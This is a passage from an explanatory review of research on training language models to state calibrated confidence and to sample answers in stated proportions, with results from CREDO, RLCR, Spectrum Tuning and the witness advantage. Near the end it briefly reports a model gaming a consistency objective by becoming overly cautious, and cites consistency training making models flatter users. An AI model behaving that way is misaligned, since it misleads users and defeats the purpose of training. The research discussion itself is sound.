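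On maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method with a single confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. It was not trained on TriviaQA or GPQA (a set of hard science questions), but it also had the lowest ECE on both. The difference between the model's two stated confidences shows how much the reasoning changed its confidence on each question.

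### Replacing the written number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the trouble comes from writing the confidence as text. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low. After the model has answered and discussed its confidence, a program reads the scores *z* of these tokens and computes

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}.$$

A gap of 0.85 between the scores gives 70%. Because *q* is a smooth function of the model's weights, the training algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to reduce the squared error, without needing the model to write a better number by chance.

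On maths problems, Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.094 in one run with CREDO and an average of 0.159 over three runs with RLCR. CREDO was also more accurate, partly because it gives more weight in training to responses whose outcome differs from the stated confidence. CREDO produced 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR's written numbers.

Fan and colleagues also read RLCR's confidence from the digit probabilities, to check whether sampling the number was the only problem. This raised its AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 but barely changed its ECE, so the training method matters too.

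A readout of this kind resembles the probes described earlier, except that training shapes the whole model to support it. It is not a stated probability in the ordinary sense. Users can see it only if they have access to the token scores or the developer displays it, and even then they get only one number for one answer.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

People who use a model often want it to answer only when it is sure enough. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward that depends on a confidence threshold *t* given in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer scores −3, so an answer with a 70% chance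 of being right has an expected reward of −0.2 and the model should abstain.

Training on random thresholds failed. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it abstained too much even when there was no penalty for mistakes.

The alternative was to have the model state a confidence *q* and let a program withhold the answer if *q* was below *t*. Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision unchanged. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

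$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward, so a model trained with it in effect learns to abstain correctly for users with every possible tolerance for mistakes, where all tolerances are weighted equally.

One study trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.177, compared with 0.560 after training only for right answers. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the smaller model solved 40%.

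Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as the training signal. Multiplying the steps' confidences can hide overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead worked better, since a wrong solution then gets a low overall confidence only if at least one step has a low confidence. It raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79.

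### Do the gains transfer?

Training for calibration nearly always improves stated confidence on new tasks compared with training only for right answers, but that is an easy standard to beat. A harder standard is a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If that accuracy is *a*, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). Real models don't know their accuracy on a new task in advance, but a model that did could get this score without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

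| Training and test | Accuracy | Brier score, trained only for right answers | Brier score, trained for calibration | Brier score, always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets (Damani) | 56% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| RLCR on maths, tested on five other sets (Damani) | 51% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RLCR on maths, tested on eight general sets (Wang, Luo) | 44% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
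| CalibSFT, then RLCR on maths, same eight sets (Wang, Luo) | 46% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| RLCR reward on maths, tested on SimpleQA (Wu) | 6% | – | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Only two of the five trained models beat the constant number, both narrowly. Training on maths alone transferred worst. The range of questions in training seems to matter, since Wang, Ma and Liu found that training on HotpotQA improved confidence on clinical cases, while training on clinical cases did not help on HotpotQA.

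After training on maths, Wu and colleagues' model was better at telling which of its SimpleQA answers were wrong, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, but its calibration error was still 0.46. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers even to subjects a model knows little about, and point out that this error is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Gemini got over half the questions right, while their model got only about 6% right and could have been almost perfectly calibrated by stating 6% every time.

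### Do the samples stay collapsed?

RLCR favours a single repeated answer as strongly as an ordinary reward for correctness does. In the 70/30 example, A with an honest confidence earns 0.49 and B earns 0.09. If the model answers A with probability *s*, it earns

$$0.49s + 0.09(1-s) = 0.09 + 0.4s,$$

which has the same slope as the reward for correctness alone. The two slopes match because A and B have the same expected Brier loss when the model reports honestly. Damani and colleagues also used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective preserved the base model's spread.

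The best policy is therefore to answer A in every call and state 70%, which is calibrated but not faithful. Training a model to state a whole distribution doesn't change this, because the best policy is still to state the same distribution, with the same top answer, in every call.

Puri and colleagues measured how often answers repeat. On the medical task, three separate calls to a model trained with ordinary RLCR gave an average of 1.5 different diagnoses, compared with 1.9 for a model trained only for right answers. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the averages were 1.9 with ordinary RLCR and 1.8 with training only for right answers.

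Models trained to list several answers produced more variety. Ten calls to a model trained to list three correct diagnoses produced about eight different diagnoses per question, while 30 calls to a model trained to give one produced about four. However, each list had to contain three different diagnoses, so some of this variety comes from the format and would not appear if the model were asked for a single answer.

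## Can training make samples follow the stated distribution?

Calibration rewards improve the probabilities a model writes but don't make its answers more varied. Other groups have trained models so that their sampled answers follow a target distribution. In most of these experiments, the target comes from the prompt or from data, not from the model's description. The training therefore closes the gap between stated and sampled distributions only if the model also states the target correctly.

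### Training on a list of valid answers

The loss used in pre-training can also teach a model to sample from a known distribution. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, are a different team from the developers of verbalized sampling. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to minimise

$$-\sum_{y \in T} q(y)\,\log \pi(y),$$

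where *T* is the set of valid outputs, *q* the target distribution and π the model's distribution. As in pre-training, this loss is lowest when π equals *q*. For a 70/30 target it is −0.7 log π(A) − 0.3 log π(B), so a model that almost never answers B pays a heavy penalty.

If the whole target distribution can't be listed, training can use a sample of about 200 outputs instead. When models were trained on a sample of 200 American baby names, most of the names they produced were not in the sample, so they had not simply memorised it. In 1,000 calls, the models without this training gave 129 to 225 different names, and the trained models gave 442 to 490. A sample of real babies had 714.

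Zhang and colleagues also trained models on five of six tasks (generating names, African countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. Entropy rose on the unseen task for all three models. Their answers were therefore more varied, but this doesn't show that they came in the right proportions.

In the last experiment, Llama 2 13B wrote 1,000 fictional biographies. Before training, 966 of the people were women and 764 were born in 1985. After training on the six simple tasks, 762 were women and 211 were born in 1985, which is more varied but still lopsided. The number of women came close to half, at 487, only after training on 210 balanced combinations of gender, birth year and birthplace.

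### Training on named distributions

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used targets that a program can generate with little compute. In each prompt, they requested one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They trained 12 chat models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and held back 12 others for testing.

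The study compared two training objectives. The "soft" version computes the right probability for every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the target distribution assigns 20% to the number 10, 30% to 12 and 50% to 25, and the model writes one digit per token. The first digit should be 1 half the time and 2 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%. The "hard" version draws numbers from the target distribution and trains on each one as the correct response. Averaged over many draws, it rewards the same probabilities, but each example carries less information, so this version used about ten times as many updates.

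The main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target. Both versions reduced it by a median factor of two to four on unseen families and unseen parameters. One of the unseen families had four separate peaks, while no family in training had more than one peak inside its range. With equal numbers of updates, Baldelli and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two versions.

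The training also had mixed effects on how models responded to requests such as naming a random city. The table compares four models before and after soft training. The usefulness score, from NoveltyBench, credits only responses that differ from earlier ones. The ability score combines five short tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Distinct answers in 100 calls | Usefulness | General ability |
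|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11, then 49 | 3.4, then 4.1 | 0.68, then 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6, then 40 | 2.3, then 2.9 | 0.72, then 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36, then 19 | 3.4, then 3.1 | 0.48, then 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36, then 73 | 3.8, then 2.2 | 0.46, then 0.33 |

Usefulness rose for eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-20B's responses became more varied but worse. The clearest general decline was on GSM8K maths problems, perhaps because the training consists of short answers with no reasoning.

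Baldelli and colleagues also ran the 2024 method on four of their models. It improved three of them, but its next-token errors were still 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as the new method's. The older benchmark tests names and fruits, which the 2024 method trains on, while the new method trains on numbers. With the tested task left out of training, each method did better on two of the four models, so neither was clearly better on this benchmark.

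For exact draws from a specified distribution, Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator, which uses less compute and makes no errors. Their training is meant for requests where nobody has listed the options or their probabilities.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained on a much wider range of material, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, individual preferences, poems and random draws. They also started from base models, aiming to make them easier to use without first narrowing their range of outputs.

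Each training text consists of a task description followed by many outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the output tokens. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it minimizes its expected loss by matching its probabilities to the distribution of outputs. It can use earlier outputs to improve its predictions of later ones. For example, if the first few survey answers come from someone who distrusts the government, the model should predict that later answers will also show distrust.

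The table gives averages over versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks from sources not used in training. The first row is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, where lower is better. The other rows give the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as generating text in a required format.

| Measure | Base | Chat | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
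| Divergence from the target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Spectrum Tuning improves a lot on chat models but only a little on base models in matching a target distribution. It did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in one. Its larger gain over base models is in producing valid answers. Without examples, the base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% there.

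Chat training had apparently not removed the models' ability to spread their answers. When Sorensen and colleagues started from chat models instead, the average divergence was again 0.069, though the models gave slightly fewer distinct valid answers.

On standard tests, however, the tuned models perform about as well as the base models and generally worse than the chat models. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single response and covering a whole distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each.

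### Rewarding each draw for the group's error

Supervised methods need either the target probabilities or examples drawn from them for every training prompt. Arabi and colleagues also had the target probabilities, but used them to reward the model's own samples. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO draws a group of responses to one prompt, rewards each response, and subtracts the group's average from each reward to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

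Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model produces a group of nine As and one B. The group's TV distance from the target is 0.20. If every draw receives a reward of −0.20, the group average is also −0.20, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Arabi and colleagues give each draw its own reward. If draw *i* has outcome *x*<sub>i</sub>, the reward is

$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - f_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),$$

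where *q* is the target probability and *f*<sub>−i</sub> is the frequency of that outcome among the other draws. They call this the witness advantage, after the "witness function" in statistics, which shows where two distributions differ. The ten draws in the example get these rewards:

| Draw | Target probability | Frequency among the other nine | Reward | Advantage after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
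| Each of the nine As | 0.70 | 8/9, or 0.89 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| The single B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The mean reward is −0.28. Subtracting it from each reward gives B a large positive advantage and each A a small negative one, so the next update makes B more likely.

A draw is left out of its own frequency because including it would make every outcome look more common than it is. If the B were included, for example, its frequency would be 0.10 and its reward only 0.40. Arabi and colleagues show that this error pushes the model towards fewer outcomes.

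To see why the reward leads to the target, consider its average. The other draws contain outcome *x* with frequency π(*x*) on average, where π is the model's real distribution. The average reward for *x* is therefore 2(*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)), which is positive if the model produces *x* too rarely and negative if it produces *x* too often. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before subtraction of the mean, the average update moves the model straight down the slope of

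$$\sum_x \bigl(\pi(x) - q(x)\bigr)^2.$$

This sum is zero only if the two distributions are equal. It also equals the extra loss, on Brier's original scale, that a forecaster expects from reporting π when the true distribution is *q*. The method therefore applies a proper score to the model's samples, unlike an ordinary reward for right answers, which is an improper score.

Subtracting the mean adds a slight pull towards common outcomes. With the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used, this pull moves the best solution by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

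A more serious problem arises if the model has collapsed completely. If all ten draws are A, each gets a reward of −0.60, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero. A model that answers B 1% of the time would still produce at least one B in about half of all groups of 64. But the score gap that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o on a 70/30 target implies one B in about 2.5 million calls, so almost every group would contain only A and have zero advantages. The supervised loss avoids the problem because it uses the probability of B directly, even if B never appears in a sample.

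### Results for the witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on 80 targets from five families in about an hour on one GPU. Excess TV, the distance beyond what a perfect sampler would score, fell 79%, from 0.477 to 0.101, on the training targets outside the Zipf family, in which many outcomes are very rare. The next table gives median results on unseen targets, again without Zipf, and on two general tests, MMLU and IFEval (which tests instruction following).

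| Training | Excess TV, unseen parameters | Excess TV, unseen families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised, as in the 2024 method | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

On unseen families, the witness advantage removed 36% of the error, about twice as much as the best method that changed only the prompt or the temperature. Some of the remaining errors are large in relative terms. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the trained model's probability of heads was 4.1%, down from 67.8% before training but still about eight times the stated rate.

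Supervised training produced better samples than the witness method on familiar families with new parameters and slightly worse ones on new families. The witness method's main advantage was that it did not damage the model's general abilities. Supervised training did damage them in this comparison, which used a 1.5B model, but other supervised setups may not. Zhang and colleagues found little change in their models' writing and reasoning scores. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, MMLU scores rose slightly on average, although maths scores fell. Both teams trained only small adapters.

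Two simpler rewards helped show which part of the method mattered. In one, Arabi and colleagues split 256 draws into four subgroups and scored each subgroup as a whole, which avoids the zero advantages, but the median error on the training targets outside the Zipf family did not fall. In the other, each draw got only the sign of its witness advantage, so the reward showed whether an outcome was too common or too rare but not by how much. This worked about as well as the full reward, except on Zipf targets, where the median TV distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. With groups of 64, the sign for an outcome with a 0.1% target stays positive on average until the model produces that outcome about 1.1% of the time.

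The method did better on simpler choices. In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urns of coloured balls and on country-level answers to opinion questions, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV. It also removed 61% to 72% on an untrained task, choosing books as a member of a demographic group would. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

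In another test, the urn and opinion prompts omitted the probabilities, so the model had to count the balls or rely on what it knew about a country. Training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%. This test provides better evidence than the others that the model can sample from a distribution it works out itself, although it had trained on similar questions with the answers stated.

These results all come from one 1.5B model and from tasks with a finite set of outcomes that a program can recognise and count. The same reward could in principle give partial credit for similar responses, which would allow example texts to serve as the target, but Arabi and colleagues leave this to future work.

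### Keeping the variety in open-ended text

Story writing has no finite list of outcomes, and even a sample of good stories would not show how often each kind should appear. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, take the base model's variety as the target. They argue that SFT teaches a model both how to respond well and which subjects to write about, and that developers usually want only the first.

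Their method makes the choice of subject visible as text:

1. Before pre-training, another language model labels each passage with tags such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
2. In SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags for the response and the response. The loss ignores nearly all the tags, so this stage mostly leaves the model's habits in choosing them alone.
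3. In use, the model receives a prompt, samples some tags and writes a response that fits them.

If *x* is the prompt, *z* the tags and *y* the response, the method aims for

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z),$$

with *R* from pre-training and *Q* from SFT. The variety comes from *R*. One sampled set of tags called for a story set in Baghdad, for example, while ordinary SFT models kept writing about girls in cottages.

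Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters. They measured the entropy of features such as the setting and the main character's name in stories that began "Once upon a time". At the largest size, entropy was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 with ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost with ordinary SFT. Accuracy on standard tests was about the same as with ordinary SFT (62.3% and 62.4%).

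Both halves of the method were necessary. If the model skipped the tags when it wrote, the score was only 7.01. If the tags appeared in SFT but not in pre-training, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so a developer can't repair an existing chat model this way. The experiments stopped at SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would persist after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, which could still favour certain tags.

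In a related test, Springer and colleagues varied how many topics the SFT stories covered, from 48 down to 5. Ordinary SFT models narrowed along with their data, but the tagged models narrowed much less. This supports the explanation that models pick up a narrow range of subjects from SFT data.

The tags describe what a single response will be about but don't include probabilities. The method therefore keeps responses varied but doesn't make them match any distribution the model could state.

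### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for agreement between a model's responses in general. Ordinary training scores each response on its own, but some faults appear only when one compares several. For example, a model may give a sensible answer every time while agreeing with whatever political view each user mentions. The paper proposes a function that scores a set of prompts and responses together, and notes that many existing training methods are special cases of this approach.

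Some of these scores compare a model's behaviour with its description of itself, and training can change either one. A self-description objective changes the description to fit the behaviour, for example by training a model to predict its own answers. A self-alignment objective changes the behaviour to fit the description, or to satisfy the model's own judgement of that behaviour. Training a model so that its samples follow a stated distribution is an example of self-alignment.

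Pres and colleagues favour this approach because checking whether two responses agree is often easier than writing the correct response, and often needs no answer key. They add that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably would be easier to audit. They acknowledge that consistency can make a model rigid where it should adapt to context, and cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users.

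Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency score in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives. The same problem arises with stated and sampled distributions. A model that always answers A and states 100% for A is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always answers B and states 100% for B. A reward for agreement alone gives both the same score as a model that states 70/30 and samples 70/30.

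### Which side should change?

When a model's samples don't match the distribution it states, training should change the samples if the prompt gives the target distribution and the model describes it correctly. If the prompt instead asks the model to predict its own answers, training should change the description, because the samples are what the model was asked to predict.

With opinion surveys, both the stated and the sampled distributions can be wrong. GPT-4o's description of the Pew results was about twice as accurate as its pooled persona answers, so training the answers to match the description would roughly halve their error. But it would also copy the description's mistakes into every simulated survey. Real survey data, where it exists, is a better target. The 1.5B model's written probability lists were as wrong as its samples, so training on them would have been pointless. Arabi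 and colleagues instead took the correct probabilities from outside the model.

For questions with one right answer, however, agreement between the stated and sampled distributions may not be desirable. If A is right 70% of the time, a model that always answers A and states 70% confidence gives its user the best available answer and an accurate estimate of its reliability. Forcing the two distributions to agree would make the model either less accurate or less well calibrated, so the gap between them is not an error here.

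Pres and colleagues describe a calibration objective that allows for this gap, because it compares stated confidence with the share of the model's samples that are correct rather than the share that agree. But as they point out, the objective needs an answer key, and consistency alone can't provide one.

Varied answers to factual questions can still be useful when users can't trust the model's stated probability, because repeated sampling gives them another way to judge its uncertainty. But each estimate requires many calls instead of the one needed to get a stated probability.

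A single model might learn to vary its random draws while keeping its factual answers consistent, because a request for a random draw usually looks different from a factual question. The training prompts in these experiments mostly ask for draws, which should help the model distinguish the two. However, Baldelli and colleagues tested general ability with greedy decoding, so their results would not show whether a model trained to vary its random numbers had also begun to vary its answers to factual questions.
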